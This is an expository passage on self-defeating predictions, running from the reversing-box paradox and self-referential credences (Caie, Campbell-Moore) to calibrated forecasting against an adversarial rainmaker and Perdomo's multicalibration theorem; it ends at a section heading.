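Takács also argues that people can never predict their own decisions. Suppose Peter's brain is deterministic, and a computer uses a full description of it to calculate what he will decide. When he reads the answer, his brain changes, and the calculation is out of date. But the change need not affect his decision. If he was going to order paella, reading "paella" may leave him just as keen on it, and the forecast is then self-consistent. A prediction about oneself is bound to fail only if learning it always changes the outcome, as it does with the box.

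### What a predictor inside the world can know

Ismael questions whether determinism ever implied that a predictor inside the world could foresee everything. Laplace's intellect has to know the state of the whole world, and Ismael argues that no part of the world can find this out. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, settles what will happen next, because something missing from the list could exert a force and change the result. The predictor would also have to know that the list was complete, and it cannot learn that by adding more events.

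Special relativity imposes a similar limit. Because nothing travels faster than light, there are always some events that could affect the flash but could not have affected the prediction. Suppose the predictor answers one minute before the flash, when a burst of radiation is 10 million kilometres from the box and heading towards it. The burst will arrive in about 33 seconds, early enough to disturb the box before the flash, but no sign of it can have reached the predictor by the time it answers.

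This shows that an embedded predictor can never be completely certain, but it does not explain what is special about the reversing box. Radiation could also disturb the box that always flashes red, yet anyone could predict it correctly nearly every time.

The more helpful half of Ismael's answer is that the predictor can't calculate the flash without accounting for its own prediction, which interferes with the result. It has to predict what it will predict, and once it has done that, it has to change its prediction. This is Grunberg and Modigliani's regress in a case where no value could end it. Ismael remarks that such interference is negligible when predicting the tides in New Zealand but very disruptive when predicting people.

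### Dorst's objection and the Humean answer

Dorst argues that limits on knowledge cannot solve the puzzle, because a predictor could learn much about the past state of the world, guess that it had missed nothing, and happen to be right. Dorst also describes a universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are occupied or empty and change by simple rules. If the grid had clearly labelled edges, an inhabitant could apparently survey all of it and learn its total state. A predictor with the right state and the right laws should calculate the right colour. But if it enters that colour, the box makes it wrong, and Dorst asks what could have stopped it from guessing correctly.

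Dorst answers with a Humean view of the laws of nature, on which laws summarise everything that ever happens and do not make anything happen. Its best-known version comes from David Lewis, who, with Richardson, had earlier replied to Scriven. If laws are summaries, the wrong prediction and the flash that falsifies it are part of what they summarise. Correct reasoning from a true summary and the true past state could not have led the predictor to a false prediction. So if the predictor had the state right and calculated correctly, it must have been wrong about the laws.

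Dorst compares this with guessing a melody by playing a note on the same piano. The note becomes part of the melody, and someone could rig the code so that each guess turned the melody into a different one. On the rival view, laws already exist and govern what happens. Dorst likens them to a stone tablet on which God has written the whole future in plain English. Someone who reads "red" on the tablet and enters it will see a green flash, so they must have misread the tablet, however carefully they checked. Dorst finds this mysterious because nothing about the tablet explains the mistake.

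Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, used the puzzle to argue that the freedom to defy predictions is compatible with determinism. By Dorst's account, Ismael defended the Humean solution then but later gave it up. Dorst wants to restore it but admits that it works only if facts about the future do not exist yet, because otherwise the complete summary would already be there to guess. That view of time is hard to reconcile with relativity, which has no single present moment for the whole universe.

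This seems too much to accept, because the failed guess has a simpler explanation. In one of Dorst's examples, a researcher called Avi guesses the past state of the universe and its laws. Her colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a reversing box and enter the result. Dorst thinks Avi should lose confidence in her guess when she hears of the plan, since the guess must be wrong if Trey calculates correctly. But if her guess is true, it implies everything Trey does, so he cannot both calculate the right colour and enter it. His calculation would have to cover itself, including its own result. Avi has better reason to doubt that Trey can succeed than to doubt her guess, whether laws govern events or summarise them.

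Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, give another reason to look beyond the laws of nature for an explanation. They imagine a being that receives information from the future instead of calculating, and that tells the box what the box will do. The box still does the opposite. The being uses no laws, so a theory of laws cannot explain why it fails. Garrett and Joaquin compare the puzzle to someone saying, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs, and because you hear this you will not have eggs," which is incoherent whatever the laws of nature are.

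Dorst accepts that the situation is logically impossible but would still prefer an explanation, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. The wiring provides one, because an announcement is correct only if the light it names flashes, and making the announcement causes the other light to flash.

### What remains predictable

The box is still predictable. An outside observer who knows the state of the world and tells the box nothing can predict every flash. So can a technician in the next room who sees which button the predictor presses. The predictor can too, by deciding to press the red button and writing "green" in a notebook before pressing it. The note will be correct as long as nobody enters it into the box.

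The paradox does not refute determinism either. Takács says it refutes "scientific determinism", but defines this as the claim that every event is predictable in principle. The paradox is consistent with the ordinary claim that earlier states fix later ones, because the button and the wiring determine each flash. The ability to defy a prediction is also not evidence of free will, since two wires are enough to produce it. Syrakos suggests that our own ability to frustrate predictions might also result from how our brains are wired.

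Most of the remedies work as badly for the box as for a human contrarian, but a response schedule works better for the box, because it leaves open what a person would do without a forecast. If the box does nothing until someone presses a button, then a schedule saying that the red button turns on the green light and the green button turns on the red light describes everything it can do. Publishing this schedule does not press a button, so the box cannot make it false.

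## The belief that is true only if it is doubted

A predictor can be right about the reversing box by keeping its prediction private. This doesn't help when the outcome depends on what the predictor believes. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves about Alice, an employee who is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she can't act well enough to fake it. She will get the promotion if and only if her confidence that she will get it is below one half.

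If c is Alice's confidence, as a number from 0 to 1, the response function is:

R(c) = 1 (promotion) if c < 1/2
R(c) = 0 (no promotion) if c ≥ 1/2

This is the threshold rule again, and no value of c is self-consistent. If Alice's confidence is 0.3, she gets the promotion, so her confidence was too low by 0.7. If it is 0.9, she doesn't get it, so her confidence was too high by 0.9. Any confidence below 1/2 is too low by more than 1/2, and any confidence of 1/2 or more is too high by at least 1/2, so the smallest possible error is 1/2, when her confidence is 1/2.

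An error of that size can be reasonable. Someone who gives a fair coin a 1/2 chance of landing heads is off by 1/2 however it lands, and could not have done better. But if Alice knows her boss's rule and her own confidence, she can work out what will happen. At 1/2, she can tell that she won't get the promotion, so her confidence should fall to 0. At 0, she can tell that she will get it, so her confidence should rise to 1, and then it should fall again. This is the same regress as Grunberg and Modigliani's, except that no forecast is announced to a public.

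Philosophers often study the sentence "My confidence in this sentence is below one half", which is related to the liar sentence. Its truth depends only on how confident the person considering it is that it is true.

### Caie's calculation

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), the philosopher Michael Caie argued that a rational person in this position might break the rules of probability. One of those rules is that confidence in a claim and confidence in its negation must add up to 1.

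Campbell-Moore identifies two arguments in Caie's paper, the first of which is about self-knowledge. Suppose Alice obeys the rules and is certain how confident she is that she will get the promotion. If her confidence is at least 1/2, she is certain that she won't get it, so the rules require her confidence to be 0. If it is below 1/2, she is certain that she will get it, so the rules require her confidence to be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so she can't obey the rules and also be certain of her own confidence.

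The second argument is more surprising because it starts from accuracy, which philosophers usually cite in defence of the rules. Suppose someone's confidence is 0.5 that it will rain and 1 that it won't, which adds up to 1.5. If the penalty for each number is its squared error, the total penalty is 1.25 if it rains and 0.25 if it stays dry. With confidences of 0.25 and 0.75 instead, the totals are 1.125 and 0.125, so the penalty is 0.125 lower in either case. Under squared error, for any confidences that break the rules, there are some that obey them and have a lower total penalty whatever happens.

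That comparison assumes that the weather is the same whatever anyone believes. Alice's promotion does depend on what she believes, so Caie proposed that she should score each state of mind only against the outcome it would bring about. Let x be her confidence that she will get the promotion and y her confidence that she won't. Her penalty is then:

(1 − x)² + y² if x < 1/2, because she gets the promotion
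x² + (1 − y)² if x ≥ 1/2, because she does not

| x (promotion) | y (no promotion) | What happens | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | promotion | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | promotion | 1.125 |
| 0.49 | 0 | promotion | 0.2601 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no promotion | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no promotion | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | no promotion | 2 |

When x is below 1/2, the best y is 0, and the penalty falls towards 0.25 as x rises but never reaches it. When x is at least 1/2, the best choice is x = 1/2 and y = 1, which gives a penalty of exactly 0.25, the lowest available. If Alice obeys the rules, so that y = 1 − x, her lowest penalty is 0.5, twice as high, at x = y = 1/2.

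The pair 0.5 and 1 also appeared in the rain example, where switching to 0.25 and 0.75 lowered the penalty whatever happened. But if Alice makes that switch, her boss promotes her and her penalty rises from 0.25 to 1.125.

Alice ends up certain, correctly, that she won't get the promotion, and also half confident that she will. The 0.5 keeps her boss from promoting her, and since y has no effect on the outcome, she can set y to the correct value. This is hard to imagine in an office, where someone certain of being passed over would surely seem to lack confidence. The calculation works only if her boss looks at x and ignores y. The truth of the self-referential sentence depends, by definition, on x and not on y, so Caie's argument is stronger for that sentence than for Alice.

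### Campbell-Moore's reply

Campbell-Moore published a reply to Caie in 2015 and expanded it in *Self-Referential Probability*. She argued mainly by applying Caie's scoring method to similar sentences and showing that its advice gets worse.

One result undercuts the first of Caie's two arguments, which suggested that self-knowledge requires breaking the rules of probability. It concerns the sentence "My confidence in this sentence is at most one half". A confidence of exactly 1/2 scores best, and it makes the sentence true. But the sentence describes the person's own confidence, so someone who follows Caie's method is only half confident of a truth about their own state of mind. Giving up the rules of probability therefore does not make the method compatible with self-knowledge.

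The method also recommends different levels of confidence for claims that obviously mean the same thing. "I will get the promotion" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "I will get the promotion, or 2 + 2 = 5". If Alice's boss responds only to her confidence in the first, she scores best by assigning 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second.

If confidence can be any number, the method's recommendation can even be negative. Suppose a claim is true exactly when someone's confidence in it is above −1/4 and below 1/2. Any confidence in that range makes the claim true and has a squared error above 0.25. A confidence of 1/2 makes it false, with a squared error of 0.25, and −1/4 also makes it false, with a squared error of only 0.0625. Caie could require confidence to lie between 0 and 1, but Campbell-Moore points out that the pursuit of accuracy would then no longer explain why it must.

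Finally, the advice depends on how we measure error. Campbell-Moore constructs a claim that is true if confidence in it is at most 0.5, or if confidence in it is at most 0.6 and confidence in its negation is at least 0.2. Confidence of 0.6 in the claim and 0.2 in its negation gives a total squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for confidences of 0.5 and 0. But the total absolute error is 0.6 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Absolute error matters here because it tracks the losses that a bookmaker could guarantee by trading with someone who bets at their stated confidence. So the most accurate confidences by Caie's method can expose someone to larger guaranteed betting losses than necessary.

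The betting result is the least damaging of these, since Campbell-Moore also argues that people in Alice's position shouldn't bet at their stated confidence. At 0.5, Alice would pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if she gets the promotion, and the ticket would be worthless. At 0.3, she would sell the same ticket for 30p and then owe £1. The advice about equivalent claims is harder to accept, because Alice could see from the meaning of the two sentences that they are either both true or both false.

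### Judging a belief by its effects

Greaves (2013) gives a simpler example of how pursuing accuracy can lead to strange beliefs. Emily is walking in a garden and can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. Each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out if she is certain that the child in front of her exists, but all ten will come out if she is certain that the child doesn't exist.

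If Emily believes the first child is there, as she can see, the best she can do is give each of the other ten a chance of 0.5, for a total penalty of 2.5. If she denies that the first child is there, she gets a penalty of 1 for that mistake but can predict the other ten perfectly. She would be more accurate overall if she believed something she could see was false. Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe, and Greaves's example suggests that rational belief can't simply be whatever belief would make someone most accurate.

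Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein replied that pursuing accuracy does not require anyone to take the bribe. They distinguished the value of *coming to hold* a belief, which includes its effects, from the value of the belief as a description of the world. A belief should fit the facts, and making the facts fit the belief does not count in its favor. Emily should therefore compare possible beliefs against the world as it is, where there is a child in front of her.

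Campbell-Moore accepts this distinction and works out what it means for the self-referential sentence. To apply this to Alice, suppose she currently gives the promotion a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3. Under Caie's method, she should move to 1/2 and 1. A second method uses her current probabilities to calculate the expected penalty of each alternative, and under it she should stay where she is. The third method selects the confidences that fit the outcome her current state of mind will produce. At 1/3 she will get the promotion, so under this method she should move to 1 and 0.

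The second method ignores what Alice knows about herself. Campbell-Moore compares her with Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that she is certain it landed heads. Sophie's probabilities obey all the rules, so they are acceptable under the second method.

Campbell-Moore therefore prefers the third method, which fits Konek and Levinstein's account. The method rules out Caie's advice but leaves Alice with no belief she can keep. Once she moves to 1 and 0, she won't get the promotion, so by this method she should move to 0 and 1, and then back again. Konek and Levinstein explain why Alice shouldn't use her beliefs to control her boss, but she still has no accurate belief to adopt.

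Some philosophers still defend judging beliefs by what would happen if someone held them. The *Counterfactualism Handout* contrasts this view with more popular "actualist" norms, such as believing what is in fact true. This dispute matters less for a public forecaster than for Alice, because publishing a forecast is plainly an action with effects. Both sides accept that any confidence Alice could have would be inaccurate, and they differ only over what she should do about it.

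### When self-knowledge is slightly blurred

The regress depends on Alice knowing exactly how confident she is, and real people don't know their confidence to several decimal places. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives an example in which a brain scanner will check someone's beliefs at 10 o'clock tomorrow. The person considers the claim that they will then give this very claim a probability below 80%. The suggested response is to hold a probability so close to 80% that the person can't be sure whether the scanner will find it above or below, and to think it about 80% likely that the scanner will find it below.

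This works because the blur replaces the jump in the response with a steep slope. Suppose the scanner's error is equally likely to be anywhere from one percentage point too low to one too high. The chance of a reading below 80% then falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the person's confidence rises from 79% to 81%. A confidence of about 79.4% is self-consistent, because it gives the scanner a 79.4% chance of reading below 80%. The continuity theorem of 1954 guarantees that such a value exists. The value gets closer to 80% as the scanner's error shrinks.

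A similar result holds for a logical inductor, an idealised program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. When it considers a series of sentences that each say "the program will give this sentence a probability below p", its probabilities converge on p. *Logical Induction* (2016) shows that the program's estimate for such a sentence also depends on how precisely its later probability is specified. When p is 0.5, the program gives the sentence a very low probability on the condition that its later probability is exactly 0.5, because the sentence is then false, but a probability of roughly 0.5 on the condition that its later probability is only extremely close to 0.5.

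So if Alice's self-knowledge is slightly imperfect, she can reasonably settle on a probability near 1/2. She will still be off by about 1/2 when her boss decides, but no more than someone who gives a fair coin a 1/2 chance of landing heads, because she can no longer work out the result in advance. If her self-knowledge is perfect, she needs a different solution.

### Holding a set of probabilities

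Campbell-Moore suggests that Alice's confidence should be indeterminate, meaning that a set of probabilities represents it better than any single one. Philosophers already use such sets, called imprecise probabilities, for people with too little evidence to settle on a number. Alice doesn't lack evidence, so her case is a new reason for using them.

To test a set of probabilities, we replace each one with the probability that would be accurate if Alice held the original, and check whether we get the same set back. If Alice holds 0, the accurate value is 1, and if she holds 1, it is 0, so the set {0, 1} stays the same. Campbell-Moore calls this set stable, even though neither probability in it would be accurate if Alice held it.

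Each member of the set also obeys the rules of probability. One gives promotion a probability of 0 and no promotion a probability of 1, and the other reverses them. If the set is acceptable, Alice has an alternative to Caie's combination of 0.5 and 1.

The set does not include 0.5 or any other value between 0 and 1. Many supporters of imprecise probabilities would add these values and say that Alice's confidence covers the whole range. Campbell-Moore rejects this because no confidence that Alice could have would make 0.5 the accurate value.

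In another of her examples, taken from Caie, a basketball player whose confidence is below 1/2 is certain to make a free throw, and otherwise has a 10% chance. The stable set is {0.1, 1}. In a third example, which reverses Alice's problem, someone can do a handstand exactly if they are at least half confident that they can. Confidences of 0 and 1 are each stable alone, and the set {0, 1} is stable too. Stability therefore does not require this person to choose the confident belief, or even a definite one.

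Campbell-Moore developed the proposal further in the 2018 talk *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, which recommended imprecise probabilities for people who would want to change any opinion they adopted. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021) uses a theory of indeterminate truth to find states of mind that do not undermine themselves in this way.

The most serious objection came from Jack Spencer, whom Campbell-Moore credits in a footnote. If Alice's state of mind is the whole set {0, 1}, and she knows her own mind, she should know that too. Whether she is promoted then depends on how her boss treats that set. If the boss promotes anyone whose confidence is not definitely at least 1/2, Alice will get the promotion, and she can work this out and become certain of it. If the boss promotes only people whose confidence is definitely below 1/2, she can work out that she won't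 get it. In both cases she has a reason to replace the set with a single number, and the regress starts again. Campbell-Moore left the problem for future research.

The set is more convincing for the self-referential sentence, because a sentence about an indeterminate state of mind might be neither definitely true nor definitely false. But a promotion either happens or it doesn't, so in Alice's case the set avoids the conflict only as long as nobody asks what her boss will do.

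The set also gives Alice little to act on. If someone offers her, for 50p, a ticket that pays £1 if she is promoted, the ticket is worth £1 according to one member of the set and nothing according to the other. She can't use accuracy to choose between them. Campbell-Moore suggests scoring a set by collecting the penalties of its members, and under squared error the result for Alice is {0, 2} whether or not she gets the promotion.

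In Campbell-Moore's account, anyone who reasons about a person whose confidence is a set of probabilities may end up with a set as well. If Alice's confidence were a single number, a colleague who knew it could predict whether she would be promoted. Because it is a set, the colleague's confidence in her promotion is {0, 1}, even though the colleague's own belief has no effect on what the boss does.

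## The daily forecaster whose opponent sees every forecast

Alice's boss makes only one decision, but suppose a rainmaker applies the same rule every day, making it rain exactly when the announced chance of rain is below 50%. No single forecast can match what follows, but the daily forecaster's record as a whole might still be accurate.

In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed, in an exchange in a statistics journal, that a forecaster who follows a fixed rule cannot count on this. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, sets out the rainmaker's strategy. Ten days against it might go like this:

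| Announced chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 80 points |
| 40% | 3 | 3 | 100% | 60 points |
| 50% | 3 | 0 | 0% | 50 points |
| 80% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 80 points |

The forecasts were badly calibrated, even though their average, 47%, was close to the 50% of days on which it rained. The usual calibration score is the average gap between each forecast and how often it rained after that forecast, weighted by the number of days the forecast was used. Here it is 65 points, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0. The score can't fall below 50 points however many days we add, because it rains after every forecast below 50%, which leaves a gap of more than 50 points, and stays dry after every other forecast, which leaves a gap of at least 50.

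If the forecaster uses a deterministic rule, the rainmaker can work out today's forecast without hearing it. The rule always gives the same forecast for the same past record, so the rainmaker can run it too, as Scriven's chooser did with a secret prediction. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, make this point about every deterministic method. Secrecy protects a forecaster only if the rainmaker cannot calculate some part of the forecast.

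### Drawing the forecast by lot

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who draws each day's forecast at random, with suitable odds, can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. The rainmaker may know the whole past record and the forecaster's method, including today's odds, but must choose today's weather before seeing today's draw. Foster and Vohra circulated the result in 1991 but did not publish it until 1998. Hart (2022) writes in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected it without review because it "cannot be true".

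Hart's own proof, which he found in 1995, starts with an easier problem. Suppose the forecaster knew how the rainmaker chooses the weather, including the odds of any lottery involved. The forecaster could then announce the true chance of rain each day, rounded to the nearest 10%. A forecast of 70% would cover days with a true chance between 65% and 75%. Over enough of those days, luck would typically add no more than another 5 points of error, so it would rain on 60% to 80% of them. The forecaster can therefore keep the error to about 10 points against any rainmaker whose strategy is known.

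The forecaster does not know the rainmaker's strategy, so Hart uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies to games between two players who each have finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If one player could achieve a given result against any strategy of the other by knowing it in advance, that player also has a single strategy that does at least as well against all of them. For example, in a game of guessing which hand holds a coin, a guesser who knew the hider's odds could be right at least half the time, and one who does not know them can guarantee the same by picking a hand at random, with equal odds.

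Lewis and Richardson rejected a step of this form in Scriven's argument. The step is valid here by the minimax theorem, because the game is finite and the players can randomize. Oakes and Dawid showed that it fails without randomization.

Hart also calculated that N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N. An error of 10 percentage points therefore takes at most 1,000 days, but the bound for an error of 1 percentage point is a million days, or about 2,700 years. Other methods may be faster, but a long-run guarantee can be of little use to someone with a few hundred forecasts to make.

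### One day of the lottery in numbers

The minimax proof shows that a suitable lottery exists but doesn't construct it. Foster and Hart gave a simple method in their paper on forecast-hedging. The forecaster uses only round numbers such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and records how often it rains after each forecast. If the frequency of rain after one of these forecasts exactly matches it so far, the forecaster announces that forecast. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often after the lower one and not often enough after the higher one, and the forecaster chooses between them at random.

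Suppose it has rained on 11 of the 20 days with a forecast of 40% (55%) and on 9 of the 20 days with a forecast of 50% (45%). The errors are +0.15 and −0.05. The forecaster draws each forecast with probability inversely proportional to the size of its error, which gives 40% a probability of 1/4 and 50% a probability of 3/4.

Today's error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus the forecast. Multiplying it by the old error shows how today's weather affects the record. If the product is positive, the two errors have the same sign, and today's makes the old one worse.

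| | If the draw is 40% | If the draw is 50% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.090 | −0.025 | +0.00375 |
| Dry | −0.060 | +0.025 | +0.00375 |

Rain worsens one forecast's record and improves the other's, and a dry day does the reverse. The odds make the expected error the same whether or not it rains, so the rainmaker gains nothing by choosing the weather. The small remaining error comes from the 10-point gap between the two forecasts, and a finer grid reduces it. Foster and Hart prove that the long-run calibration error is at most half the gap between neighbouring forecasts, which is 5 points here.

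If the rainmaker sees the draw before choosing the weather, the forecaster loses this protection. The rainmaker can bring rain after a forecast of 40% and a dry day after 50%, choosing the damaging entry in each column. The expected damage rises elevenfold, to 0.04125, and the forecaster's record never improves.

With this method, a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting", because the forecaster only arranges for new errors to offset old ones. They still think calibration is useful, since it lets a traveller in an unfamiliar city act on a 70% forecast without studying the local forecaster's habits.

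### Hidden draws, announced draws and probabilities

Lotteries and probabilities are easy to confuse. A forecaster who tosses a coin to decide whether to announce "rain" or "dry" uses a lottery but states no probability, while one who announces 50% every morning states a probability without using a lottery. Foster and Vohra's forecaster does both, using a lottery to choose which probability to state. What the rainmaker can do depends on which of these the forecaster reveals, and when.

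| What the forecaster does | What the rainmaker knows in time | Can the rainmaker ruin the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a number and announces it | The number | Yes |
| Draws a number and reveals it after the weather | At most the odds | No, apart from a small error |
| Announces a probability without a draw | The number | Yes |
| Announces the odds of the draw and hides the result | The odds | No, apart from a small error |

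Announcing a randomly drawn forecast fails against the rainmaker, as it did against Scriven's contrarian, and every forecast still misses by at least 50 points. Announcing a probability without a draw fails in the same way, which supports Scriven's claim that a contrarian could defy statistical predictions too.

Hiding the draw until the rainmaker has acted protects the record, but it makes the forecast useless to anyone who needs it beforehand, unless the forecaster can tell them without the rainmaker finding out. A hidden draw between "rain" and "dry" is also only a guess.

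When a forecaster picks forecasts at random, announcing the odds of each one does slightly more harm than keeping them secret. V'yugin describes a rainmaker who sees only these odds, keeps it dry when a forecast above 50% is more likely than not, and makes it rain otherwise. If the possible forecasts stay at least a fixed distance apart, this rainmaker can repeatedly push the average error on one side of 50% up to a quarter of that distance, or 2.5 points for forecasts 10 points apart. The forecaster can make this error as small as desired by spacing the forecasts more closely, but cannot eliminate it with any fixed spacing.

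But the announced odds are not an accurate forecast of today's rain. If the forecaster draws 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, the average is 47.5%, which listeners may take as the chance of rain. V'yugin's rainmaker would respond to those odds by making it rain for certain. The hidden numbers can be calibrated over the years even though anyone who knows the rainmaker's rule can see that today's average is wrong.

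### Treating nearby forecasts as the same

A forecaster who has to announce every number in advance can still pass a weaker test called smooth calibration, which Foster and Hart studied in their 2018 paper. Ordinary calibration puts days with a forecast of 49.99% and days with a forecast of 50.01% in separate groups, while smooth calibration combines nearby forecasts before comparing them with the weather.

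Against the rainmaker, the forecaster can announce 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then stays dry on odd days and rains on even days, so it rains half the time, which is close to every forecast. Foster and Hart proved that a deterministic forecaster can achieve smooth calibration against any opponent, including one who hears each forecast before acting. If people respond to forecasts by a fixed continuous rule, the same guarantee implies that most forecasts are close to self-consistent. In the gradual bar, where a forecast of f brings 100 − f people, the forecaster would end up near 50.

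Whether smooth calibration is good enough depends on what people do with the forecasts. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% would carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. In their later paper, Foster and Hart answer that people whose cutoff is 50% should hardly care what they do at 49.99% or 50.01%, and could choose at random when the forecast is that close. The umbrella owner would then be wrong only half the time. This advice is reasonable for the umbrella owner, but an institution with a fixed threshold cannot follow it, and its threshold may be causing the jump.

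Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, reached a similar result in 2005 by imagining a sceptic who bets against the forecaster. A ticket pays £1 if it rains, and its price is the forecast, so at 60% it costs 60p. Before the forecast, the sceptic has to say how many tickets they would buy or sell at every possible price. If that number changes continuously with the price, the forecaster can always prevent the sceptic from making money:

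- If there is a price at which the sceptic would neither buy nor sell, announce that price.
- If the sceptic would buy at every price, announce 100%, so that a ticket costs as much as it could ever pay.
- If the sceptic would sell at every price, announce 0%, so that the sceptic gets nothing for the tickets.

If a sceptic believes the chance of rain is 60%, and buys fewer tickets as the price approaches 60p, the forecaster would therefore announce 60%. To obtain calibrated forecasts, Vovk and colleagues designed a sceptic who would get rich if the forecasts near any value failed to match how often it rained on the days they were made for. A forecaster who never lets this sceptic profit must therefore keep the forecasts calibrated.

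The method needs the sceptic's bets to change continuously with the price, for the same reason that the 1954 theorem on self-consistent forecasts needs continuity. If the bets jump from buying to selling, there may be no price at which the sceptic places no bet. Suppose a sceptic buys ten tickets at any price below 50p and sells ten at any price of 50p or more. Against the rainmaker, a forecast of 49% earns this sceptic £5.10 and a forecast of 50% earns £5, so the sceptic makes at least £5 every day.

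Vovk and colleagues applied defensive forecasting to Dawid's rainmaker and found that the forecasts must approach 50%. They also found that an observer who can read the forecasts only to a limited number of decimal places will never detect the problem. Vovk adds in *Predictions as statements and decisions* that the tests can be as close as we like to sharp-edged ones, provided they are continuous.

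Defensive forecasting also works on ordinary data. In a simulation by Vovk and colleagues, the forecasts stayed close to those of a standard method during 1,000 random results with even odds. The forecasts dropped fairly quickly when 1,000 zeros followed, then rose again during the next 1,000 results, which were all ones, pausing for a while around 50%.

In their survey of these methods, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, Perdomo and Recht (2025) describe a forecaster who calculates a smoothly calibrated number and then randomly rounds it up or down. If forecasts are rounded to multiples of 5%, 89% should become 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 89%. (Their own example mistakenly swaps these two probabilities.) The rounding restores ordinary calibration, apart from a small error, but only if the opponent acts without seeing the rounded forecast.

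### Perdomo's theorem

Perdomo turned these methods into a general answer to Morgenstern, who had thought accurate social forecasts impossible. Perdomo's forecaster does not know the response function R and has to learn from experience, in two stages:

1. For n rounds, the forecaster uses a method such as defensive forecasting. Each round produces a rule that turns facts about a case, such as a student's grades, into a forecast. The forecaster announces the forecast and observes the outcome.
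2. The forecaster keeps all n rules. For each new case, the forecaster picks one of them at random and announces what it gives.

Perdomo judges the result by a list of tests. Let x be the facts about a case, p the forecast and y the outcome. A test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, and the forecasts pass it if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero. If c is always 1, the test only compares the average forecast with the average outcome. If c is 1 for students at one school and 0 for everyone else, it makes the same comparison for that school. Forecasts that pass many such tests are called multicalibrated.

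The test of averages is easy to pass on its own. Perdomo and Recht show that if a forecaster always predicts the previous day's result, the average forecast after T days is within 1/T of the average outcome. Against the rainmaker, this forecaster might start at 0% and see rain, then forecast 100% and see a dry day, and so on. Every forecast is as wrong as possible, but after any even number of days the average forecast equals the average outcome.

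Perdomo's theorem covers longer lists of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test in a list C is at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log |C| + log(1/δ))/n).

Here |C| is the number of tests, and Regret(n) is a limit on the total error the first-stage method can build up on any of them in n rounds, whatever the outcomes. For a finite list of tests continuous in the forecast, a version of defensive forecasting keeps Regret(n) to at most √(n|C|). With ten tests and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million. The computing time is manageable, growing with n² and the number of tests.

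The theorem assumes that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that forecasts do not change the facts x. It puts no condition on R, so the response can jump anywhere, and the subjects hear the number the forecaster draws. This seems to conflict with the rainmaker's ability to ruin any announced draw.

The two results are compatible because Perdomo's result still requires the tests to be continuous, although it no longer requires R to be. The theorem is useful only if the first-stage method keeps Regret(n) small against an opponent who sees each forecast, and Oakes and Dawid's example shows that no deterministic method can do this for a test that is discontinuous at 50%. If no announced probability is self-consistent, we can always design a test that Perdomo's forecaster fails. Let c be 1 for every forecast that is too low for the response it produces and −1 for every forecast that is too high.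 The errors then all count in the same direction, so no lottery can make them cancel.

Some descriptions of the result leave this condition out. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes multicalibration as always achievable, and Kehrenberg and colleagues report that perfectly calibrated predictions are possible. Perdomo's introduction also mentions passing tests based on all bounded functions, but the formal theorem covers only continuous ones.

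### A lottery between 49.9% and 50%

The rainmaker shows how much the condition matters. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.5 − ε or 0.5, each with probability 1/2. It rains after 0.5 − ε and stays dry after 0.5. For a test c that depends only on the forecast, the average of c(p) × (y − p) is

¼ × [c(0.5 − ε) − c(0.5)] + ½ × ε × c(0.5 − ε).

If c is continuous, its values at 0.5 − ε and 0.5 get closer as ε shrinks, so both parts approach zero. With ε = 0.001, the forecasts are 49.9% and 50%, which average 49.95%. It rains half the time, so the error on the test of averages is only 0.0005.

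Now let c be 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and −1 for all others. The average becomes 0.5005, because the test adds up the size of each day's error, so errors on wet days don't cancel errors on dry days. Anyone who sees which number the forecaster announced can predict the weather perfectly.

A continuous test can do nearly the same if it is steep enough. One that falls from 1 at 49.9% to −1 at 50% also gives 0.5005. The forecaster could move the two numbers closer together, but an even steeper test would still distinguish them. For any finite list of continuous tests, some gap is small enough, but no single gap works for all continuous tests. Perdomo formally states that, with a similar lottery, one forecaster works for all of them, but the gap in the proof depends on the test. The proof therefore supports only the weaker claim that for each test there is a forecaster that works.

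### Passing the tests without being informative

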